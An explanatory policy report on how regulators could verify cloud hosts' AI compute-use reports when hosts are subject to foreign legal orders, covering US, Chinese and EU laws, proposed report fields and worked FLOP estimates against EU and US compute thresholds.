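# Verifying compute-use reports when the cloud host is subject to foreign legal process

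## What a compute-use report is and how foreign law can affect it

A compute-use report is a declaration of the AI computing that a particular set of hardware performed over a particular period, including the customer, the type of work and the amount. Training the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together in large data centres. Chips in those numbers are easier to count than ideas or lines of code, so people who want governments to keep track of advanced AI often start from computing power, or "compute".

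Compute-use reports are mostly still a proposal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how one might work under US export controls. The cloud provider would collect its logs of which customer had which chips, its billing records and, where available, readings of how heavily the chips were used or how much power they drew. It would then total each customer's use, check that total against the hours billed, and send the result to the export authority or an accredited auditor twice a year. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, but the authority could already attach reporting conditions of this kind to a chip export licence.

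The procedure assumes that the company holding the records is subject to the law of the government that wants to check them. Often the company is also subject to the law of another government, which may be able to demand the same records and forbid the company to disclose the demand. There is little about this problem in research on compute verification. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argues for using cloud companies as intermediaries between AI firms and regulators, states that it does not explore the international legal side in detail. Cloud lawyers and certifiers deal with foreign orders, but they focus on government files and personal data. No known scheme certifies a compute-use report against foreign legal orders, so most conclusions about how such orders affect these reports are inferences from two separate bodies of work.

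### The parties

The AI developer trains a model or runs it for users. It usually rents the chips from a host, the company that operates the hardware or cloud service and holds the usage records. Some leading AI companies act as their own host by running their own data centres, and others have exclusive partnerships with one of the big cloud companies. Heim and colleagues therefore want reporting schemes to cover internal use, so that a company can't avoid reporting by declaring that it is not its own customer.

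A cloud host may have a parent company in another country. The Dutch government recently blocked the US firm Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider that supports the national login system, DigiD. Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* explains that the government objected to American ownership itself, regardless of whether Kyndryl had misused any data.

The hardware supplier designs or sells the chips, and its role can continue after delivery. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the chip designer Nvidia is developing software that estimates where a chip is from the time signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's own servers. A supplier that runs such software holds evidence of its own, which a verifier or a foreign state may want.

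The verifier is the authority, treaty body or auditor that checks the report. A foreign state here means any state other than the one the verifier works for, and foreign legal process means a foreign state's binding orders and demands. Whether an order is foreign therefore depends on the verifier, so a US warrant is foreign to a French regulator but not to a US agency checking the same data centre.

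### What the host records, and why governments want it

A cloud host keeps records so that it can bill customers and keep its machines running. Heim and colleagues used providers' privacy policies and conversations with providers to work out what a typical host knows. It has the customer's name, billing address, payment details and the internet addresses from which people log in, as well as which hardware the customer requested and for how many hours. It generally measures power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some hosts also record how busy each chip is. It does not normally have the customer's code, training data or model, which providers usually cannot inspect, by design. An Amazon Web Services (AWS) representative told a French parliamentary inquiry that the company does not know what its customers use its services for.

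A host can keep these records for years and show them to a government only in response to a warrant. A reporting duty requires the host to send them, or a summary, even if no one has asked about a particular customer.

A host's report gives the verifier a second account to compare with the developer's. The developer knows far more about its own work, but Heim and colleagues think that self-reports from AI companies may not be reliable, because the incentives to obscure the results are growing. If a developer declares several small training runs and the host's logs fit one very large one, the verifier has reason to ask for an explanation. Using hosts is also efficient because each serves many developers, although a developer can spread its work over several hosts and stay under a threshold at each.

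Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a use for host reports after a violation has occurred. A host or its government can be expected to notice a violation on the host's machines before an international verifier does. Suspicion falls on the customer if they report it and on the host if they don't.

Customers can fake much of their identity information, but Heim and colleagues judge that it is very hard or impossible for them to alter the host's billing data on hardware and hours. The host, however, wrote that data and could presumably rewrite it. Avellar and Grunewald accept that most of the checks they propose involve some trust in the exporter or chip owner, who could falsify the documents. Where the host is also the developer's investor or exclusive partner, its account is not very independent of the developer's.

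### Truth and confidentiality

A verifier must check two things about a report, and foreign law affects them differently. The first is whether the report is true and complete, meaning that its figures match what the hardware did and no customer or cluster is missing. The second is whether only people entitled to see the report and its underlying records have had access to them.

A host can be subject to foreign orders without filing a false report, and it can file a false report without being subject to foreign orders. It could give all its logs to a foreign intelligence agency and still report its compute use accurately to the chip-hour (one AI chip allocated for one hour). A host that has never received a foreign order might leave out its largest customer for commercial reasons. Deception does not require a foreign government's involvement. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated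 with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

Collecting more usage metadata (records of who ran a workload, when and on how many chips) helps a verifier test the reported figures, but it also leaves more records that could be seized. Even without any code or data, these records can reveal a company's plans to a competitor or a rival state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff in verification built into chips. It finds that the mechanisms that verify most also meet the most severe political objections, and that perfect privacy and perfect verification are "fundamentally in tension". It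 seems likely, though this is an inference, that hosts and customers who expect the records to leak will try to report less, so poor confidentiality would eventually make the reports less complete as well.

### Four effects of a foreign order

The most familiar effect of foreign law is disclosure, where the host has to hand records to another state. *Rapport n° 199* (Richard, 2025), written for the French Senate, lists US, Chinese and Indian laws that can force companies to give up data they hold. The US and Chinese laws expressly apply outside those countries' own territory.

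It is hard to establish how often this happens to European customers. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records a May 2026 hearing at which the French arms of Microsoft, Google and AWS testified under oath. Microsoft's witness said that it had never passed on data from European public administrations, and that for private companies there had been one case in the past three years. AWS said it had given the US government no data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Heise's *Not sovereign* reported that Microsoft France's general counsel had earlier told the French Senate, also under oath, that he could not promise that public-sector data would never go to the US government, but that this had never happened.

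As part of their reassurance at the 2026 hearing, the companies said that a provider has nothing readable to hand over when a customer encrypts its data and keeps the key. That argument covers the customer's content, but encryption probably does little to protect the records behind a compute-use report. Those records are the host's own bills and allocation logs, which it has to be able to read to charge customers. The witnesses were talking about customer data, so this conclusion about compute records is an inference.

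A host compelled to disclose data is often also under a secrecy order, which forbids it to reveal that it has received a demand. Google's witness told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that US rules do not allow the company to discuss demands under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a US surveillance law. Google publishes only a range for these demands, from 0 to 500, and its French staff know nothing more precise. The inquiry's chairman questioned how the other companies could give near-exact counts when some of the demands are secret. AWS answered that its transparency reports cover every type of request.

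A secrecy order prevents the host from fully answering when the verifier asks whether any foreign state has demanded the records, though it does not change the compute figures. A local manager who does not know of the demand may also say "no" in good faith. A "no" is therefore weak evidence that the records have stayed confidential.

A foreign order might also interrupt cooperation by forbidding the host to deal with the verifier or to keep serving a customer. There is less evidence about this. During the same hearing, the inquiry's rapporteur mentioned in passing US sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, and AWS said that its European sovereign cloud would keep working even if Europe were cut off from the world. The sanctions show that a state will use legal tools against people who work for an international body. AWS's remark is a company's claim about an event that has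 not occurred, and neither example involves a host stopping a compute-use report.

If a foreign order did stop a host from reporting, the verifier would have to decide what the missing report means. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats a failure to report as a sign of the host's complicity. That inference is much weaker when a foreign order could also explain the failure, especially an order the host is forbidden to disclose.

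The last possibility is pressure to misstate, where a state makes the host file false figures. Disclosure laws do not provide for this. The CLOUD Act, the 2018 US statute on data held abroad, obliges providers to "preserve, backup, or disclose" communications and customer records, in the wording that Bitkower and Orpett quote. That wording does not cover entering a false number in a report to someone else. China's intelligence law, as Richard quotes it, imposes a broader duty to support, assist and cooperate with the intelligence services, which an agency could conceivably stretch to cover falsification. But a claim that a state can compel a host to falsify its usage logs needs a legal basis, and preferably a case, to support it. A state could also pressure a parent company informally, without using a statute, but that claim would need evidence too. Misstatement under pressure is possible,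 but a host's exposure to a foreign disclosure law is not by itself a reason to think its figures are wrong.

### Why the location of the servers does not settle the matter

Suppose the German subsidiary of a US company runs a data centre in Frankfurt and reports its customers' compute use to an EU authority. A US court orders the parent to produce one customer's usage records and to tell nobody. If the parent has what US law calls possession, custody or control of its subsidiary's records, it must produce them, even though the servers are in Germany. European law may forbid the transfer, in which case the company cannot comply with both laws. If the parent complies with the US order, the report to the EU authority remains as accurate as before, but the authority does not know that a copy of the underlying records has gone to the United States. The staff in Frankfurt may not know either.

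Germany can claim jurisdiction because the building is there, but the United States still has a claim too. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two principles of international law behind these claims. The territorial principle covers conduct on a state's soil or with substantial effects there, while the nationality principle allows a state to claim jurisdiction over its own people and companies wherever they act. Microsoft once tried to resist a US warrant for emails by arguing that it stored them in Ireland. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce data in their possession, custody or control wherever it is, and the Court then declared the dispute moot (Congressional Research Service, *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*).

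European ownership does not fully shield a provider from US legal demands either. If a European provider has a US subsidiary, US authorities can serve the subsidiary, and Global Data Review (2019) notes that the demand can extend to data held by the foreign parent if the subsidiary has possession, custody or control of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Hawkins and colleagues that treats the chip supplier's nationality as a third level of sovereignty over compute, after territory and the provider's nationality.

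The Frankfurt arrangement is common. Richardson and colleagues gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US-operated share of the value was 56%. Assuming that 54% of world capacity is inside the United States, they estimate that the US government could have a jurisdictional claim on about 76% of global compute (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The estimate is rough because it uses money invested as a stand-in for computing capacity, 36% of the value in the dataset has no identified operator, and information on Chinese data centres is scarce. Whether a government with such a claim can actually get the records depends on its enforcement power, how far the company cooperates, and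 agreements between the states involved.

Several governments and companies have responded with sovereign clouds, which are cloud services whose ownership, operation or location is meant to limit foreign legal or operational control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty, which is about jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is about who can see and run the systems. The French service S3NS changes who owns the host. It uses Google's technology, but the defence company Thales controls it, and Google has only a non-voting observer's seat. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud remains part of an American group and mainly changes where the work happens and who does it, by keeping its infrastructure, staff and day-to-day operation inside the EU.

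## Specifying what the report must state

Whoever owns the host, a verifier can't check a report without a definition of what it should contain, and current law only partly defines this. As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor US export law requires a cloud host to regularly report all the AI computing done on its machines. The EU requires developers to report the compute used to build their largest models. The United States requires chip suppliers, and through them data centres, to find out whether customers are owned by companies from China or other restricted countries.

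### The EU duty falls on the developer

The AI Act uses training compute to identify the models that need the closest supervision. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications) can count as posing "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. The Act calls the developer the "provider", but writers on compute governance use that word for the cloud company.

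The host has no duty to report under these rules, even if the whole training run took place on its machines. A company that both runs a cloud and develops models, such as Google, must notify the Commission about its own models but not its customers'.

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the figures still come from the developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups and several researchers, including Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about things like compute use. Reports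 from cloud hosts would be one way to verify such claims.

The threshold may also change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. If the EU raised the number, a report that gave the chips and hours would still be usable, while one that gave only "below 10^25" would still be true but of little use for sorting models under the new rule.

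### What counts towards the threshold

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) told developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute for the main training run, later fine-tuning, and generating synthetic training data that is not public, even if the developer discards some of that data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out compute for evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, and training auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning.

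A host could not apply these rules from its own records. Generating private training data and answering users' questions are both inference, which means running a trained model. They may look alike from outside, but only the first counts towards the threshold. Developers may also leave out recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to save memory. A host that measured what its chips did would include that work, so a host and a developer could honestly report different totals.

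Developers may use any estimation method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this much error partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training ends. They are expected to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

The guidelines describe two common methods. The hardware-based method estimates compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. The architecture-based method estimates it from the model itself. For many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). By this method, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A host normally knows neither P nor D, so it has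 to use the hardware-based method.

### US duties on hosts and suppliers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law-journal note on the constitutional limits of such requirements, lists some of the details these reports would have included: the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

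In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reports on training runs. The customer-identification part also rested on an order from the first Trump administration, so the revocation removed only part of its legal basis. Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025, and its formal status since then is unclear.

A rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026, imposing a different set of duties through export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through remote computing. BIS also maintains that an October 2023 rule already prohibited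 such rentals, so a host's older customer records could matter.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, combines capacity across linked sites, and takes account of the direct customer's ultimate parent company.

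The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. Under US export rules, a chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operations. A chip that performs 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips. TPP measures capacity, unlike the EU threshold, which counts the operations performed. Running those 750 chips for a year at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A restricted company could therefore stay within the US limit and come close to the EU threshold.

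Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include restricted companies. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a refusal or inability to provide enough information is a warning sign. Katten goes further, writing that the rule presumes a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre will not answer. Data centres that already provide more than the limit to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

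Much of this information goes to the chip supplier, not directly to the government. For a verifier outside the United States, this is another way customer information can leave the host. A European data centre might tell an American supplier who its customers are without receiving a court order. This is an inference from how the rule works, not a reported case.

Companies must report to BIS when they use an exception for commercial recommender systems, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-headquartered recipients are exempt, but the exemption carries a reporting duty. Law firms differ on who must report. Katten writes that the recipients must do so every month, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU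 Remote Access* (2026) places the duty on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. Some details may change, as BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

State laws have mostly focused on developers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to test models above a compute threshold and take other precautions. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train such a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, also use training compute to define the largest models. SB 53's threshold is 10^26 operations. As enacted, both laws require reports from developers but not from hosts.

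### The fields of a checkable report

No existing duty produces a complete report, so a new scheme would have to define one. The fields below combine the inputs that the Commission uses to estimate compute with the data that Heim and colleagues found hosts already record.

| Field | What the report should state | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Type, number, location and peak rate of all AI chips, including unused ones | Host |
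| Period | Start and end dates, and any change in the number of chips between them | Host |
| Customer | Legal name and ultimate parent company | Host knows the account holder; only the customer may know who is behind it |
| Chip-hours | The total allocated to each customer | Host |
| Workload type | Training, fine-tuning, inference or other work | Customer; the host can sometimes infer it |
| Utilisation | Share of peak speed achieved, and whether it is measured or assumed | Customer; some hosts have related readings |
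| Estimated FLOP | The total and the method | Either can estimate it from the hardware; normally only the customer can from the model |
| Idle time | Unallocated chip-hours, and allocated chip-hours that nobody used | Host knows the first; it may need extra readings for the second |
| Error range | A range for each input as well as for the total | Each party for its own figures |

The inventory has to include unused chips so that the verifier can check whether the hours add up. Otherwise, a host could leave out a cluster and the remaining figures would still be consistent with each other.

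The customer's name also may not identify who is really renting the chips. A well-funded customer could rent them through a shell company, and the host's bill might accurately name only that company. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from the checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a client's real owners. Checking every cloud account this way would be a lot of work, but the checks could be limited to the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model.

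The report should give dates and chip numbers as well as total compute, because the total alone doesn't show how fast a customer was computing. A developer can split its work between hosts, so Heim and colleagues want each host to estimate both the rate of computing and the total. A customer may have enough chips to reach a threshold but leave the host before reaching it. Only the customer knows its total across all hosts, unless a verifier can combine their reports.

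Heim and colleagues classify AI workloads as design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) or deployment. A host can make a reasonable guess about the largest jobs. A customer that keeps tens of thousands of chips on a fast network busy at a steady rate, while exchanging little data with the outside world, is probably training a large model. But customers can disguise their work, and smaller jobs are harder to tell apart, so the report should state whether the customer declared the workload type or the host judged it.

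Utilisation is easy to misread. A host's monitoring software may show that a chip was busy all day, but a busy chip can spend much of its time waiting for data and achieve less than half its peak speed. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate compute. The theoretical approach combines the chips' peak speed and the time they were available with an assumed level of utilisation. The empirical approach uses measurements, such as readings from counters on the chips that record how many instructions they have executed. Reading these counters may require a tool from the chip's manufacturer. The report needs to state which approach the host used, because a measured utilisation of 40% is better evidence than an assumed one.

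### From chip-hours to FLOP

The hardware-based estimate is a multiplication:

**FLOP = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation**

The peak rate is in FLOP per second. If the number of chips changes during the period, the host can calculate each stretch separately and add the results. The European Commission applies the formula to an unnamed language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. With a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

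For a larger case, take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second. Over 30 days, it has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours available. The host's declared hours add up to this total: 6.1 million for one customer's training run, 0.6 million for inference and 0.5 million idle.

The training run's 6.1 million chip-hours are about 2.2 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation they performed 8.8 × 10^24, below the EU threshold of 10^25. At about 45.5% utilisation, the same run would have reached the threshold, and the customer's bill would have been the same.

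The classification of the other hours matters too:

| What counts as training | Chip-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared run | 6.1 million | 40% | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| The declared run, used more efficiently | 6.1 million | 45.5% | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| The run and the inference | 6.7 million | 40% | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| All hours, including those declared idle | 7.2 million | 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 |

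The inference hours would count if the customer had used them to generate private training data for the same model. Including them would still leave the total just short of the threshold. If the idle hours had also gone into training, the total would exceed the threshold. The host would know whether it had allocated the idle chips to anyone, but it would normally have to ask the customer what the inference was for.

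The permitted error is also wide enough to change the answer. With a 30% margin, an estimate of 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP covers a range from 6.1 × 10^24 to 1.14 × 10^25, so a developer could make this estimate in good faith and still have passed the 10^25 threshold. For the whole range to stay below the threshold, the estimate would have to be no more than about 7.7 × 10^24, which in this example means a utilisation of 35% or less. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from utilisation, because the host's billing records should give the chip-hours quite precisely, and a single error range on the final total would hide that difference.

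Using the wrong peak rate can also cause an error. Many AI chips run about twice as fast when they calculate with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts operations equally regardless of precision. If the customer trained in 8-bit and the host used the 16-bit peak rate with the correct 8-bit utilisation, the estimate would be about half the correct figure. The inventory should therefore list the peak rate for each number format, and the customer has to state which format it used.

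A verifier would still have to test all these declared figures against other evidence. But if the report gives each input separately, the verifier can see which one to question.

### What the US Constitution would allow

To make such a report compulsory, the US government would have to respect constitutional limits on compelled speech and searches. Lu argues that the government could probably require objective usage figures, but would have more trouble requiring hosts to judge what a model is for or to inspect a customer's data.

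The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak, but courts are fairly lenient toward rules that require commercial disclosures. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* test, the government can require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu expects that a requirement to report when a training run happened and how much compute it used would pass this test, because hosts already collect such information for their own business.

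The January 2024 proposal also covered a model's potential capabilities, so a host might have had to decide whether a customer's model could help with malicious cyber activity, often without being able to see the model. Lu considers this a subjective assessment, which courts might examine more strictly. Lu also argues that forcing a host to write software to get around its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, since courts have treated some computer code as speech. This is less settled, because other legal scholars argue that purely functional code is not protected this way, and a 2016 dispute in which the FBI wanted Apple to unlock an iPhone ended before a court fully resolved the question.

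The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but it usually does not cover information they have voluntarily given to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court applied this principle to the telephone numbers a person had dialled. Lu thinks courts would treat records of compute purchases and usage in much the same way, which would also make them easier for US authorities to obtain in an investigation. Lu expects encrypted code and training data to remain protected. Courts have not settled this for cloud data, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not by itself create a constitutional right to privacy.

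If a law required cloud hosts to inspect customers' training data, a court might treat the hosts as government agents, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to their searches. In a case about images of child sexual abuse, a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it searched its customers' files, because the law required it to report what it found but not to search. A duty to report bills and allocation logs would not require hosts to search customers' files.

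If Lu is right, most of the fields, including chip inventory, customer and chip-hours, would be fairly safe to require. Utilisation might be harder because some hosts would have to collect new readings, though these would not normally reveal the customer's code or data. Whether workload type is safe to require could depend on how the law was written. Requiring a host to pass on its customer's declaration would probably be easier than requiring it to decide whether the declaration was true. These are inferences from Lu's argument, which relies on analogies with other kinds of records and disclosures, so a court might see a compute-reporting law differently. Lu also accepts that a narrower duty has a drawback, because the figures that are easiest to collect may not best indicate how dangerous a model is.

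## Finding which states can compel the host

Most fields in a compute-use report come from the host's records, so a verifier needs to know who else could demand those records. The host's jurisdictional exposure is the set of states that can compel the host, its parent, its suppliers or its staff, and what each state can compel. No authority appears to have published a method for working this out for compute records, so the procedure below is inferred from what the relevant laws cover and what courts have asked when companies resisted an order.

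### A procedure for mapping exposure

1. List everyone who can get at the usage records. This includes the host, its parent companies, its subsidiaries and sister companies, contractors who handle billing or support, suppliers whose software collects its own readings from the chips, and the staff who can open the logs.
2. For each of them, list the states with power over it. These are usually the states where it has its registration, headquarters, offices, staff or equipment. Some courts also claim power over a company that only sells services online to people in their country.
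3. For each state, find the laws it could use. Ask of each law whom it covers, which records it reaches, who approves an order, whether the state can impose secrecy, and how the host can challenge the order.
4. Look for laws elsewhere that forbid the host to comply.

Company registers and contracts should supply most of the first list. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud providers to publish the jurisdiction that each service's infrastructure falls under and describe their safeguards against foreign government access. But a provider could truthfully answer "Germany" for a Frankfurt data centre without mentioning its American parent company.

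Who can open the logs is harder to find out than who owns the host, and it often matters more. A billing contractor in another country may be able to export every customer's chip-hours, while a sister company under the same brand may have no access. For staff, it makes sense to start with the people who have access and then ask which states can give them orders, because starting with nationality would include many people who have never seen a usage record.

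### US orders for customer records

US police and prosecutors get customer records from cloud companies mainly through the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The CLOUD Act amended that law to add a rule about records stored abroad.

The Stored Communications Act covers communication services and "remote computing services", which means computer storage or processing offered to the public over a network. A company that rents out AI chips fits this definition easily. An AI developer that runs a data centre only for its own models probably does not, but a prosecutor could still demand its business records with an ordinary grand-jury subpoena.

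Even under the CLOUD Act, a US court has jurisdiction over a foreign host only if the host has enough of a connection to the United States. If the host has a US parent, the question is whether the parent controls the records. In civil cases, some US courts ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain documents from an affiliate, and others ask whether it could obtain them in practice. Under the practical test, a parent whose finance staff can log in to the host's billing system in Frankfurt would have trouble denying control.

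Section 2703 of the Act sets different standards for different kinds of records:

| Records | Least demanding US order that reaches them | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, length of service, types of service used, session times, network addresses and source of payment | Subpoena | No judge needed beforehand |
| Other customer records, probably including detailed chip allocations and utilisation readings | Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge, given specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
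| Content, such as code, training data and models | In practice, a warrant | A judge, on probable cause |

A lower legal standard therefore applies to usage metadata than to content. It is less clear which usage metadata a subpoena alone can reach. A prosecutor could argue that a subpoena is enough to get the number of chips a customer rented and for how long, because these are a "type of service" and a session time. A detailed log of which chips ran when looks more like the second row. No known court decision settles this for AI compute.

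Section 2703(h), added by the CLOUD Act, created a special motion for providers facing a conflict between US and foreign law, but only when they must disclose "the contents of a wire or electronic communication". Bills and allocation logs are not contents, so the motion does not cover them. Even for contents, the provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and lives outside the United States. The conflicting law must also belong to a government that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, but no EU member state does.

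A host that receives a demand for usage records still has some ways to object. It can ask a judge to cut back a section 2703(d) order that is unusually voluminous or burdensome. It can also ask the court to consider foreign law under older principles of comity, the respect courts show to other countries' laws. The CLOUD Act expressly leaves those principles in place.

Section 2705 lets a judge forbid a provider from telling "any other person" about a demand, which would include a verifier. The judge can do this if, for example, disclosure could lead a suspect to destroy evidence. The CLOUD Act has an exception that lets the provider inform a designated body in a country with an agreement, but only about demands for content. Even a verifier in Britain, which has an agreement, could not rely on that exception to learn of a demand for chip-hour records.

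### Surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the law lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension. Collection has continued because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had already approved it for another year, until March 2027.

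Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported on 20 November that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives. More than two dozen advocacy groups have asked congressional leaders not to slip a renewal into year-end bills, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. For now, a verifier should assume the United States can still use Section 702, and check again in March.

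The law covers more than communications companies. The official text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, includes remote computing services and any other service provider with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications. Congress added the equipment clause in 2024, reportedly because the surveillance court had ruled that a data-centre operator fell outside the older definition. A company that only houses other people's servers could now be covered. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1881*, the definition also includes providers' officers, employees, custodians and agents, but excludes places such as homes and restaurants.

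Whether Section 702 reaches the records behind a compute-use report is less certain. Agencies use it to target particular foreigners for foreign intelligence, and a foreign company training a powerful model could plausibly be a target. A provider must give the government the information and assistance it needs to collect that intelligence. The public text does not settle whether this duty covers the provider's own bills and allocation logs, and the relevant court rulings are mostly secret.

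The surveillance court approves the programme's general rules once a year but does not approve each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence then send directives to providers, who must keep the collection secret. A provider can ask the court to modify or set aside a directive, but its customers and a foreign verifier would normally not know about the directive.

### Chinese data and intelligence laws

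China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to assist the intelligence services and to keep secret any intelligence work they learn about. The law does not distinguish between usage metadata and content, so there is no reason to think it protects records of chip-hours any more or less than a customer's model.

The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when police and state-security agencies collect data to investigate crimes or protect national security. The agencies must follow "strict" internal approval procedures, but the law does not require a judge's approval. Neither law gives companies a way to contest a request in court before complying. That makes it hard for outsiders to learn how often agencies make such requests, or what happens to companies that refuse.

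Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese government's approval. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan and the loss of business licences. The rule would probably apply if a US export authority requested usage logs from a data centre in China. A private auditor or a treaty body might not count as a foreign law-enforcement body, but a Chinese host would take a risk by assuming so. An agreement to verify compute use in China would therefore need to include the government's permission.

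### European rules against disclosure

Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a foreign court or authority orders a company to hand over personal data. EU countries can recognise or enforce the order only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence. The article still allows the company to transfer the data on other legal grounds.

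Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* describes guidelines on Article 48 of the GDPR from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Under these guidelines, a foreign demand alone is not a legal ground for a transfer. If a foreign parent company receives the demand and asks its European subsidiary for the data, Article 48 does not directly apply, but the subsidiary must still meet the GDPR's other conditions for sending personal data abroad.

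The GDPR protects only the personal data in a compute-use record, which can include an engineer's name, login or internet address. It usually does not cover the fact that a company used 4,000 chips for three weeks, although that may be the most sensitive information in the record.

Article 32 of the Data Act fills some of this gap because it deals with *non-personal* data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Providers must take adequate technical, organisational and legal steps to prevent foreign governments from getting such data where this would conflict with EU or national law. As with Article 48, a foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without an agreement, a provider facing a conflict can comply only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

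- The order must give reasons, show that it is proportionate and be specific, for example by linking the data to particular suspects.
- A court in the foreign country must be able to review the provider's objection.
- That court must have the power to take account of the interests that EU law protects.

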